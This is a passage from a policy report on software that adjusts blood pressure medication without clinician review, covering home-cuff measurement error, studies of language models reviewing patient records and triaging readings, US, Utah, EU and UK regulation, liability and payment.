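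Cuffless watches and rings are a worse basis for dosing than cuffs. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Parati, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026), a statement for the European Society of Cardiology, does not recommend them for clinical decisions because their accuracy has not been adequately validated. A review quoted by MDedge found that some cuffless methods, similar to those in devices regulators have cleared, added nothing to a model that predicted blood pressure without measuring it.

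Cuffless blood pressure monitors are improving. *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (Crandall, Schuessler and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype watch that passes a tiny current through the wrist. Its typical error in patients with hypertension was 6.4 mm Hg. Averaging many readings would shrink that error only if it varied from one reading to the next. If the watch always reads 6 mm Hg too high on one patient's wrist, the average of a thousand readings will also be 6 mm Hg too high.

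### Missing readings and other people's readings

Patients sometimes leave out readings they think are unusual. The hypothetical patient at the start of this report had twelve systolic readings averaging 137. If she left out the four readings above 140, the other eight would average 133.5, below a limit of 135. A rule requiring twelve readings would prevent this, but she could still send twelve if she measured again after each high reading and kept only the lower number.

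Parati and colleagues prefer monitors that store readings or transmit them, with a paper form as the fallback. Automatic transmission makes it harder to leave readings out, but it can make another mistake more likely. Suppose a woman's true average is 128 and her husband, whose pressure is 152, uses her cuff four times during the measuring period:

(8 × 128 + 4 × 152) / 12 = 136

The program would propose a higher dose for a woman already at her target because her partner's higher readings are mixed with hers. She would probably have left his readings out if she had used a paper form. Software could look for readings that fall into two separate groups, as these do. It would miss the mix-up if the couple had similar pressures, but then the mix-up would do little harm.

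### How often noise triggers an increase

Even with a perfect cuff, a home average is only an estimate. Suppose a patient's true average is 132 and the software proposes an increase at 135 or above. If her single readings scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of about 10 mm Hg, the average of twelve has a standard error, or typical error, of:

10 / √12 ≈ 3 mm Hg

The trigger is then one standard error above her true average, and chance alone will push about 16 percent of checks over it. Over six independent checks, the probability of at least one false trigger is:

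1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 65 percent

One remedy is to require two high averages in a row, as TASMINH2 and HOME BP did. The probability of a false trigger within six checks then falls to about 11 percent, but patients who need more treatment wait longer for it. A patient whose true average is 138 would typically get her increase after 1.2 checks if one high average were enough, and after 2.6 if two were required. With monthly checks, the difference is about six weeks.

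Another remedy is to take more readings at each check, which adds days instead of weeks. Taking four readings a day for a full week reduces the standard error to 1.9 mm Hg and false triggers to about 6 percent of checks. If the patient stops after seven readings, false triggers rise to 21 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the calculation treats each reading as independent, while a patient who is stressed or in pain may have high readings all week.

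Random noise in the readings is more likely to raise a dose than to lower it. In the example protocol, the dose goes up when the average reaches 135 but comes down only when the average is below 100, or below 110 with dizziness. A run of high readings therefore adds medicine that a run of low readings doesn't remove. The effect is limited, though. If the extra dose lowers the patient's true average from 132 to 127, the chance of another false increase is only about 0.4 percent per check. Some doctors would have wanted the increase anyway, since it brings her below the American goal of 130.

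A measurement mistake that the patient makes every time is much worse. The table assumes that her true average stays at 132 and that the software checks it six times.

| Measurement | Average shown | High on one check | High at least once in six | High twice in a row within six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 132.0 | 16% | 65% | 11% |
| Arm on the lap | 135.9 | 62% | Over 99% | 83% |
| Regular cuff on a large arm | 136.8 | 73% | Over 99% | 93% |
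| Arm hanging | 138.5 | 88% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Regular cuff on a small arm | 128.4 | 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

A second month of readings is a good check against chance variation, but it is almost useless for detecting an inaccurate or wrongly sized cuff, because the cuff repeats the same error. Taking more readings per week doesn't help either. Someone has to compare the cuff with another device, or measure the patient's arm to check that the cuff is the right size.

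### What the record leaves out

A correct blood pressure average can still lead to the wrong dose if the software lacks important information about the patient. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic's renewal software to have access to patients' health records or let it keep relying on pharmacy data, which list the drugs a patient has collected. Those data can leave out laboratory results, hospital notes, a bad reaction to a single dose, a recent pregnancy, or a doctor's suspicion that the patient isn't taking the tablets.

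The office decided that missing information matters most in long-term disease, where the right dose depends on what has changed since the last visit. Even so, it advised against making access compulsory. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they declined. The office gave several arguments for this:

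- The pilot's list of drugs was meant to exclude those that need routine laboratory tests.
- Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from dispensing history alone, and telehealth companies often renew drugs without seeing earlier records.
- About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut many of them out.

The first argument fails for ACE inhibitors, because titrating them requires blood tests. The second is weak, because those pharmacists and companies are mostly repeating a dose that the patient already takes. The third still matters, but a new test can partly address it. A test can give software a patient's potassium level today without ten years of records, but the software would need those records, or a patient with a good memory, to learn that an ACE inhibitor once made her throat swell.

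Records can also mislead software that has full access to them. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a language model on English health records and found several such cases. A 95-year-old man had two ACE inhibitors, ramipril and quinapril, on his medication list. The model warned of kidney injury, but a note explained that ramipril was a temporary substitute while quinapril was out of stock. A woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her list, so the model advised starting it urgently. She must already have been using insulin, probably prescribed by a hospital clinic whose prescriptions didn't appear in her family doctor's records.

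Missed tablets are harder to find because prescriptions and pharmacy records don't show what a patient swallows. If a patient collects her lisinopril every month but takes it every other day, her records will make 10 mg look too low.

### A language model reviews real patients

In that study, Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They drew patients from the records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England and deliberately included many with complicated treatment. The model had to find medication problems and propose what to do about them. A clinician experienced in medication safety then graded its answers for 277 patients.

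The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician saw a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 others. But it got both the problems and the remedy fully right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9 percent).

In one case, the model had a 67-year-old man's clinic blood pressure reading of 140/90, which was 19 months old, and his home readings of 124/76. It wrongly relied on the clinic reading, said that he had uncontrolled hypertension and recommended starting ramipril, although British guidelines give more weight to home readings.

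Normand and colleagues found that only 25 of the 178 failures by the model they tested involved a wrong fact about a drug or a guideline. In the other 153, the model misjudged the patient's situation, acted before getting enough information, misunderstood how British care works or proposed unsafe steps towards a sensible goal. It advised a patient with raised clinic readings to start ramipril without first checking that home readings were also high. For a patient with low blood pressure, it proposed stopping a beta-blocker that was also controlling an irregular heartbeat, whereas the clinician would have stopped amlodipine.

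The model's answers also changed from run to run. When the researchers repeated the test with the same records, patients whom the model had not flagged the first time had a 37 percent chance of being flagged on another run.

The clinician who rated the failures thought that about 92 percent would have caused mild harm or none if someone had followed the advice without review. About 7.5 percent would have caused moderate harm, and one might have caused severe harm. These ratings are estimates because no patient received the treatment.

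The test was harder because the model couldn't ask questions, look anything up or read doctors' full notes, and its instructions pushed it to recommend definite action. But the clinician saw the model's answers before judging each case, which probably made her or him more likely to agree with them. An agent that can phone the patient might avoid many of these mistakes, but only if it recognises that it needs to ask.

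### An agent sorts home readings

The results were better in the March 2026 study of triage, *From Days to Minutes*. AnsibleHealth, a US remote-monitoring company, tested its agent, Sentinel, on 500 home readings from 340 patients, including 228 blood pressure readings. Sentinel used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and could search each patient's diagnoses, drugs, past readings and notes. It sorted each reading into one of four levels, from emergency to no issue.

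Three clinicians from a group of six judged each reading, and the researchers compared Sentinel's judgments with the majority's. They also tested two simpler programs, one that used fixed thresholds and one that looked for readings that were unusual for that patient. The table counts a reading as needing action if the majority wanted someone to contact the patient within a day.

| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Patient's own baseline |
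|---|---|---|---|
| Readings needing action that it caught, of 104 | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| False alarms among the other 363 | 52 | 148 | 22 |

Fixed thresholds missed only two of the readings that needed action, but raised almost three times as many false alarms as Sentinel. The program that used each patient's own baseline missed 85 of them, because it learned to treat pressures that were always too high as normal. A personalised titration program could make the same mistake.

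Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies. In a separate comparison that measured each clinician against the judgement of the other two, Sentinel caught 97.5 percent of emergencies and the clinicians caught 60 percent. Sentinel gave the same answer on all five runs for 83 of 100 readings. When the clinicians judged some readings again, they matched their earlier answers about 76 percent of the time.

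AnsibleHealth ran and paid for the study, and the six clinicians were co-authors who held posts there. They all agreed on only 43 percent of the readings, so the majority view was an unreliable standard. Two doctors later supported Sentinel in most of the 17 cases where it had rated the reading as far more urgent than the majority had, but they could see its reasoning when they decided.

The study also provides little evidence about dosing. Sentinel could be cautious by alerting a person, and most of its disagreements were in that direction. A titration agent has no equally safe option, because raising the dose and leaving it unchanged can both harm the patient. It is also much easier to decide that someone should look at a reading of 172/117 than to decide whether a systolic pressure of 137 justifies raising the dose by 10 mg.

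AI developers have since released stronger models than gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.6, so neither result gives an error rate for an agent built in December 2026. Model choice made a large difference even in 2025. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.46 out of 1 on an automated measure, a smaller version scored 0.33, and a Google model with medical training scored 0.24. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its score slightly, to 0.44. A developer would need to repeat both tests with the model and settings it planned to use.

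### What a wrong increase can do

Too much blood pressure medicine can cause fainting and falls, and low pressure can injure the kidneys by reducing their blood flow. ACE inhibitors can add to that injury and raise potassium.

SPRINT, an American trial of blood pressure targets, gives a rough idea of how common these harms are. It randomised 9,361 people at raised cardiovascular risk to a systolic target below 120 mmHg or below 140 mmHg. Those with the lower target took about one more drug on average. The trial recorded the proportions of people who had a serious event or a high potassium result over about three years.

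| | Target below 120 | Target below 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Fainting | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Fall with injury | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Acute kidney injury | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Potassium above 5.5 mmol/L | 3.8% | 3.7% |

In a 2021 BMJ analysis of 58 trials, Albasri and colleagues found no clear link between blood pressure drugs and falls. But they found that the drugs nearly doubled the risk of low blood pressure and of high potassium, and raised the risk of fainting by about 28 percent. Trials often leave out the frailest people, so falls may be a bigger problem in ordinary practice.

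The extra medicine in SPRINT also prevented heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events. Each year, 1.65 percent of the patients with the lower blood pressure target had such an event, compared with 2.19 percent of the others. That is about five fewer events per 1,000 patients a year, similar to the number of extra kidney injuries, most of which healed. A patient who gets extra medicine because of a faulty cuff faces the same risks, or probably greater ones if her blood pressure was already low, but has much less to gain.

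A missed increase does the opposite harm by leaving the patient undertreated. Suppose a patient with a small arm has a true average of 137 mm Hg but uses a regular cuff, which shows 133.4. The software would propose an increase at about 30 percent of checks, compared with 75 percent if the cuff fitted. By the earlier estimate, leaving 1,000 patients' blood pressure 5 mm Hg too high for a year leads to about one extra cardiovascular event. The risk to each patient is small, but she gets no warning of it, whereas a patient who gets too much medicine may feel dizzy and call the clinic.

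### Who is most exposed

People with very large arms are at the greatest risk from a wrong reading. If a patient who needs an extra-large cuff uses a regular one, a true systolic pressure of 118 will show as about 137. A program that aimed for a displayed pressure of 129 would lower the true pressure to about 110. In Ottawa, patients whose monitors read too high also tended to be heavier, even though the nurse had checked their cuffs. Thin patients with small arms are more likely to miss treatment they need.

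Frail older people have less room for error. Parati and colleagues suggest a home systolic target of perhaps 140 to 150 for the frail and very old, but say more evidence is needed. A program with a single limit of 135 for everyone would overtreat them even if their readings were accurate. Gpt-oss-120b made a similar mistake when it recommended ramipril to get an 82-year-old woman below 140/90. The clinician thought her frailty and risk of falling might outweigh the benefit.

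Patients with several illnesses are exposed to errors in both records and models. They have more prescribers, so any one record is more likely to be incomplete. In the English study, the model's average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on four drugs or fewer and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Patients with several illnesses may also have kidneys that are less able to cope with a wrong dose.

Normand and colleagues also checked for racial bias by adding a line to each record that gave the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The scores were almost identical. That is encouraging, but the check only tests whether the model reacts to a label, not whether an agent understands patients who describe dizziness in a second language or whether some groups have poorer records.

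### How rule engines and language models fail

A rule engine makes the same mistake every time it processes the same case, and such mistakes can arise when the rules are coded. Normand and colleagues wrote ten well-known prescribing safety rules as computer code, with help from an AI coding tool, and had to drop two because the code was wrong. For the other eight, a clinician agreed that the patient needed action in 51 of 73 flagged cases. Agreement was complete for some dangerous combinations, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller in a patient with a peptic ulcer, but only 50 percent for a rule about missing liver tests.

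The 22 disagreements came from rules that were coded correctly but left out facts that changed the right decision. It took a clinician who knew the missing facts to find these omissions. More testing on the same data would not have found them, because the program was following the rules as written.

A language model can use some of those facts, as Sentinel did when it raised fewer false alarms than fixed thresholds. But a language model's mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed threshold. In three cases, gpt-oss-120b misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, first as a blood thinner, then as a calcium channel blocker and then as an opioid. A tester could not have predicted the second and third mistakes from the first. A drug dictionary would prevent this kind of error, but not the more common errors of judgement.

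A rule engine can also turn a model's small misunderstanding into a wrong dose. In the English study, a woman had two ramipril prescriptions, for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. She was meant to take both, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model mistook them for duplicates and advised stopping the smaller one. If a similar model passed her dose to a rule engine as 2.5 mg and her blood pressure was high, the engine would correctly move to the next step, 5 mg. If she then replaced only the 2.5 mg tablet and kept taking the 1.25 mg one, she would be on 6.25 mg, a dose that neither program had recorded.

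Small error rates add up when a dose depends on many facts. Suppose the model records eight facts before each decision and gets each one right 99 percent of the time:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8 percent

If the errors are independent, about one decision in 12 would then be based on at least one wrong fact. Many of those errors wouldn't change the dose. But the rule engine's log wouldn't reveal any of them, because it would show the correct rule applied to the facts the engine received. Someone would have to check the patient's own words to find the mistake.

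Errors can also pass from the rule engine to the model. If a badly fitting cuff makes the engine label a patient "uncontrolled" and raise her dose, the model may explain the increase in a clear, friendly message. That message could persuade her to take an extra tablet she might have questioned if she had seen only a number, especially if she had been feeling faint.

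## Who may permit it and who is responsible

In the United States, software that changes a blood pressure drug dose without clinician review needs two permissions, neither of which can replace the other. The FDA has to authorise the software as a medical device, and state law has to allow the person or program issuing the new prescription to do so.

Federal drug law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and states decide who gets a licence. So far, states have written their licensing rules for people.

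Insulin software avoids most of this problem. With UpDoc's product, a clinician prescribes the insulin and sets the limits, and the patient injects more or fewer units of a drug she already has. Going from 10 to 20 mg of lisinopril usually requires a new prescription. A clinic might avoid that by prescribing 10 mg tablets with the instruction to take one to four a day, as directed under a named protocol. Nobody seems to have tested whether pharmacists, insurers and licensing boards would accept those directions from software.

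### Advice and action under the FDA's rules

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from medical device rules. On 29 January, the FDA (2026) issued guidance on how it interprets the exemption, replacing a version that was three weeks old. To be exempt, software must meet all four conditions in the table. The other columns apply these conditions to two programs that might handle a patient whose home blood pressure averages 137/79.

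| Condition for exemption | Program that shows a doctor the options | Program that sends the patient a new dose |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern of measurements | Met for a single reading, uncertain for a home average | Uncertain for a home average |
| Works from medical information, such as a potassium result | Met | Met |
| Supports a health professional's decision | Met | Not met |
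| Lets the professional check the basis for the advice | Met if it shows its rule and data | Not met, because nobody checks |

It is unclear whether the FDA would treat a home blood pressure average as medical information or as a pattern. It treats one blood pressure result from a legally marketed monitor as medical information, and continuous glucose readings as a pattern. Twelve home readings over three days fall somewhere between, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum. So a program that works from home averages might count as a device even if it only advises doctors.

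The January guidance relaxed one rule, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This probably makes little difference for hypertension, where a doctor can often choose among a higher dose, a second drug and another month of readings.

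It doesn't help software that acts alone. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a summary by FDA, confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device. A program that tells a patient to take 20 mg is therefore a device on any reasonable reading, however simple its rule.

The FDA appears not to have authorised any product that adjusts blood pressure drugs without clinician review. When ARPA-H announced the ADVOCATE awards in September 2026, it called the programme the world's first attempt to build an FDA-authorised clinical AI for cardiovascular care. The first company to seek authorisation for a hypertension product would probably have to ask the FDA to create a new category. The alternative is to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the closest candidates,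 the insulin products, use a different drug and a different measurement.

The readings may come from a product with even less federal scrutiny. The FDA also said in January that it would not focus on wellness products that measure blood pressure if they meet certain criteria, according to the National Law Review. A titration program shouldn't accept readings from a watch sold on those terms, though the watch may be fine for someone curious about her health.

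### What Utah waives

Utah's AI office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, which the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2024) defines as one that lets a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, says that for most practitioners "the lines of who does what in medicine are kind of sacred", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. He sees redrawing those lines as his department's core expertise.

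The terms for Doctronic's renewal pilot are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The main changes are these:

| Ordinary rule | What changes for Doctronic |
|---|---|
| Only a licensed person may authorise a renewal | The state takes no action against the company for letting its software do so |
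| A telehealth provider takes a clinical history and gives patients access to their records | The software's questions count as the history, and it need not produce the records |
| A doctor answers to the licensing division for prescriptions in her name | The division does not discipline her merely for being the named prescriber, if she relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient |

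The last change is hard to reconcile with what the state tells the public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every clinical agreement names licensed professionals who are responsible for what the tool does, and that their licensing standards are unchanged. Doctronic's named doctors can still be sued, but the state has agreed not to enforce some of those standards for this one act. If putting a doctor's name on a prescription is meant to make the doctor careful, the agreement weakens that incentive.

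The agreement also specifies how much review each phase requires, which news reports have described inconsistently. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The office has since tightened the first phase by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move to the next phase.

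These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of 250 patients has a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 83. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases has one, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 417. That risk may be acceptable for renewals, because most of the patients have taken the same dose before. A similar pilot of dose increases would need more patients, or blood tests for all of them.

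Pharmacists provide another check. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, while Doctronic's software can't.

Doctronic's list of drugs includes lisinopril, ramipril, amlodipine and losartan, but the software may only repeat a prescription. If pharmacy data show a more recent prescription with a different dose, it must pass the case to a clinician rather than decide which dose is right. The office says that across all its refill pilots, a dose change "must come from a licensed physician".

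### The pilots added in October

Of the three pilots that Utah added in October 2026, Nolla Health's is the most relevant to titration because its software chooses a treatment instead of repeating one. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the software diagnoses mild and moderate acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels.

Nolla's software can select only from treatments approved beforehand. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding, under 18 or severely affected. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the software has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample. The state describes a stricter start, with two independent physicians approving each prescription, but less frequent reviews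 later. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Such a pilot can leave the first stage only if it shows at least 95 percent agreement with physicians and misses no hard stops, meaning cases the rules should have blocked. The hard-stop test is the better one for blood pressure drugs, because patients with a potassium of 5.8 would be so few that a program could miss all of them and still agree with physicians 95 percent of the time.

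Utah also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). But no current Utah prescribing pilot lets software change a blood pressure dose. The refill pilots forbid it, and Nolla's pilot covers only acne.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has indicated that any future proposal for new prescriptions must have fixed, rules-based guardrails and keep to low-risk care that follows guidelines. The pilots so far have not included patients who are unstable or need continuous monitoring. Amlodipine for an otherwise healthy adult might fit those conditions, while lisinopril for someone with kidney disease almost certainly wouldn't. Each test can last a year, with up to two one-year extensions, according to the office's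 *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all.

The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that technically neither state nor federal law allows AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. This inaction lets the pilot run but does not authorise it, and a later FDA commissioner could decide to intervene. Utah partly addresses the legal problem by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription, either because she approved it or because she set the protocol. If courts accept that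 setting a protocol is enough, that would also help a clinic that wanted software to change doses under a standing protocol.

### A federal bill and a licence for AI

David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, has proposed the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which would make clear that AI can qualify as a practitioner that prescribes drugs if the state involved has authorised it and the FDA has approved it. The bill itself would not permit any particular product. A state that wanted software to adjust blood pressure drugs would still have to pass its own law, and the company would need FDA approval.

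Schweikert argues that medical knowledge is growing too fast for the present system and that the technology could save time and money. In ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, objected that the bill doesn't specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School said in the same article that the technology was nowhere near ready.

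Fihn's objection has held up better. Models have improved a great deal since February 2025, but the bill still leaves the difficult choices to others. Its defenders could say this is deliberate, since states and the FDA are better placed than Congress to write a list of drugs, but the risk is that one state might write a very long list.

The House sent H.R. 238 to its Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025. A similar bill from 2023 never left committee. H.R. 238 will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law before then.

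Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician who wanted more data before Utah's launch, and his colleagues have proposed licensing clinical AI roughly as states license doctors. An AI system would have to show competence, work under supervision and stay within a defined scope, and a regulator could restrict or withdraw its licence.

In some ways, a licence would suit an AI agent better than device authorisation. The FDA judges a product for a stated use, but an agent that can discuss blood pressure can also discuss insulin, pregnancy and chest pain. A licence could set a scope of practice that allows the agent to change a lisinopril dose by one step but not to add a second drug, and a licensing board could widen that scope as evidence came in.

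But a licence covers the practitioner who passed the test, so whenever the developer replaced the language model, the board would have to decide whether the new one needed a fresh examination. Most medical boards have little experience of testing software, and 50 boards might set 50 different scopes of practice. Discipline is also harder because a program, unlike a doctor, has no livelihood to lose with its licence, so the penalty has to fall on the company. If the company could defend itself by saying that the AI was licensed, patients would be worse off than they are now.

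### ADVOCATE's route through the FDA

The publicly funded ADVOCATE programme is taking the conventional route to authorisation. It runs for four years from September 2026, and people involved expect authorisation after about three, around 2029. ARPA-H will involve the FDA throughout, so that developers and regulators can work out the requirements together before a company applies. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the programme will matter for thinking about how to monitor autonomous clinical AI continuously.

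ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to assess technical performance and clinical outcomes. ARPA-H also pays the developers, but this arrangement is still a clear improvement on Doctronic's first results, which relied on reviews by the company's own physicians.

FDA staff who have spent three years helping to design the tests may also find it harder to tell the developers that they have failed. Authorisation would cover only heart failure, the use the agents are being built for. A company that wanted to sell the same agent for ordinary hypertension would have to go back to the FDA with evidence from those patients, so authorisation for hypertension before 2030 looks optimistic by this route.

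### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union also regulates medical software separately from prescribing. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, an independent body must generally assess software that informs treatment decisions before it is sold. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in such devices. These duties do not apply yet. The Act as passed in 2024 set them to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. Human oversight in the Act means that people can understand the system, step in and stop it, but the Act doesn't clearly require a clinician to approve each dose.

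National law is the firmer obstacle. Under EU rules on cross-border care, a prescription must come from a member of a regulated health profession, and each country decides which professions qualify. Data protection law also gives patients a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates such software as a medical device. Only listed professionals, such as doctors and qualified nurse and pharmacist prescribers, may prescribe. The MHRA's AI Airlock scheme helps companies test AI devices but doesn't change who may prescribe.

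British doctors have shown how to permit unreviewed dose changes under existing rules. In the TASMINH2 trial, a GP agreed the steps in advance, the patient decided when the rule called for a change, and the practice issued the prescription. Software could take over the patient's role. This would be less legally novel than Utah's pilots, but the software would still need authorisation as a medical device.

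### One injury, four possible defendants

Suppose software raises a patient's lisinopril dose from 10 to 20 mg under a standing protocol, without clinician review. Three days later she stands up, faints and breaks her hip. Who should pay depends largely on what went wrong, and the table shows four versions of the accident.

| What went wrong | Evidence that would show it | Most exposed | Likely defence |
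|---|---|---|---|
| She said she felt "a bit swimmy", and the language model recorded no dizziness | Her own words beside the recorded facts | Developer | The clinic knew the limits of the software |
| The protocol let in patients with recent falls | The signed protocol | Clinician who approved it, and her employer | The protocol followed accepted guidelines |
| She reported dizziness on Tuesday, and nobody read the message | Times in the log | Health system | The software should have told her to seek care |
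| Her cuff read 20 mm Hg too high | A test against another cuff | Device maker | She used the wrong cuff size |

An injured patient might sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. Product claims are attractive because she may not have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims against a chatbot company go ahead.

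A device maker's liability also depends on the kind of FDA permission it has. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, protects device makers from many claims under state law. Devices that the FDA has only cleared as similar to older ones, including the insulin products, get much less protection, so a developer of titration software should not expect clearance to protect it from these claims.

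Makers of drugs and devices can often also argue that they warned the doctor, whose job was to warn the patient. That defence is hard to apply when software sends the dose to the patient without going through a doctor.

The **health system** chose the software, enrolled the patient and promised to answer escalations. It is responsible for its staff's negligence, and a log showing an overdue response to an escalation would be hard to defend before a jury. It is less clear whether the health system is also liable for the software's mistakes, as it would be for a nurse's, because the law on employers' liability assumes that a person made the mistake.

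The **clinician** who approved the protocol can defend herself by showing that a reasonable colleague would have approved it for this patient. Doctors already sign protocols for nurses and pharmacists, so courts have an existing practice to compare hers with. But those doctors can assume that a nurse will notice a patient who walks in unsteadily. A clinician who signs the same protocol for software may have to show that she considered which signs the software would miss.

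The **device maker** has the best chance of staying out of the case, because a cuff that reads 137 when the pressure is 137 worked correctly. It is more exposed to liability if the cuff model was inaccurate or the instructions didn't say which arm sizes it fits. A company that sold a watch only for wellness would argue that it never intended the readings to be used for setting doses, which would shift attention back to the developer whose program accepted them.

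The patient also has to prove that the higher dose caused the fall, and statistics alone may not do it. In SPRINT, 2.3 percent of patients with the lower blood pressure target fainted, compared with 1.7 percent of the others:

(2.3 − 1.7) / 2.3 ≈ 26 percent

On those figures, about a quarter of the faints in the more heavily treated group were due to the extra treatment. American civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent. She would need more evidence, such as a low standing blood pressure measured in the ambulance or no history of fainting before that week. A good log would be as useful to her as to the clinic.

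A patient who wins a lawsuit may not receive the full award. Suppose a jury sets damages at $500,000 and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 35 percent to the health system and 15 percent to the clinician. If the developer is a start-up that has run out of money, it can't pay its $250,000 share. In some states the other defendants may have to cover it, but in others, including Utah, each defendant pays only its own share.

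Utah's insurance rule is one of the most useful parts of its pilots. Before they enrol a patient, participating companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can pay claims themselves. They may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use, and patients keep every ordinary legal remedy. Doctronic must also protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims. Utah has told its medical board that it updated the terms "to clarify liability" and strengthened the requirements on health records.

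It is settled that a waiver of licensing rules does not stop a patient from suing, and that a company can't avoid liability by calling its software a practitioner, since no American law yet recognises software as one. It is untested whether a physician's protocol makes her the legal prescriber of a dose she never saw, and whether juries will compare the software with a careful doctor, an average doctor or other software. No court appears to have decided a case about an injury from an unreviewed AI dose change. Insurers may give the first practical answers, through the premiums they charge and the patients they refuse to cover.

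### Who pays for titration

A clinic can lose money on the software even if it has permission and insurance to use it. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, pays for remote monitoring partly according to how long staff spend on each patient, with thresholds of 10 or 20 minutes a month. If the software cuts staff time below a threshold, the clinic can lose that payment.

The example below uses invented prices for a clinic with 500 patients. Staff cost $60 an hour. They spend 20 minutes a month on each patient when they approve every change, and 5 minutes when they review only exceptions. One insurer pays $50 for each patient who gets at least 20 minutes, and another pays $30 per patient regardless of staff time.

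| | Staff cost | Left over if paid for time | Left over if paid a flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician approves every change | $10,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Clinician handles exceptions | $2,500 | −$2,500 | $12,500 |

The software costs the same in every cell, so the table leaves it out. If the clinic is paid for time, it has a strong financial reason ($17,500 a month) to keep approval, even if approval helps nobody. If it is paid a flat fee, it has a weaker reason ($7,500 a month) to drop approval, even if approval protects people. A manager's view of clinician review may therefore depend more on the contract than on any trial's results.

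Medicare has been moving towards paying for results. Its ACCESS model, announced in December 2025 and planned to start in July 2026, ties payment to measured outcomes in conditions including high blood pressure. That should favour titration software, because it rewards clinics for fixing therapeutic inertia. ADVOCATE's developers are also due to work on how insurers would pay for their agents.

Paying clinics for lower blood pressure has its own danger, since a clinic can earn the bonus without anyone checking the patient's potassium, or because a cuff reads too low. An insurer that wanted safe titration would also make payment depend on blood tests done on time and escalations answered by the deadline. A careful standing protocol already requires a log of both.
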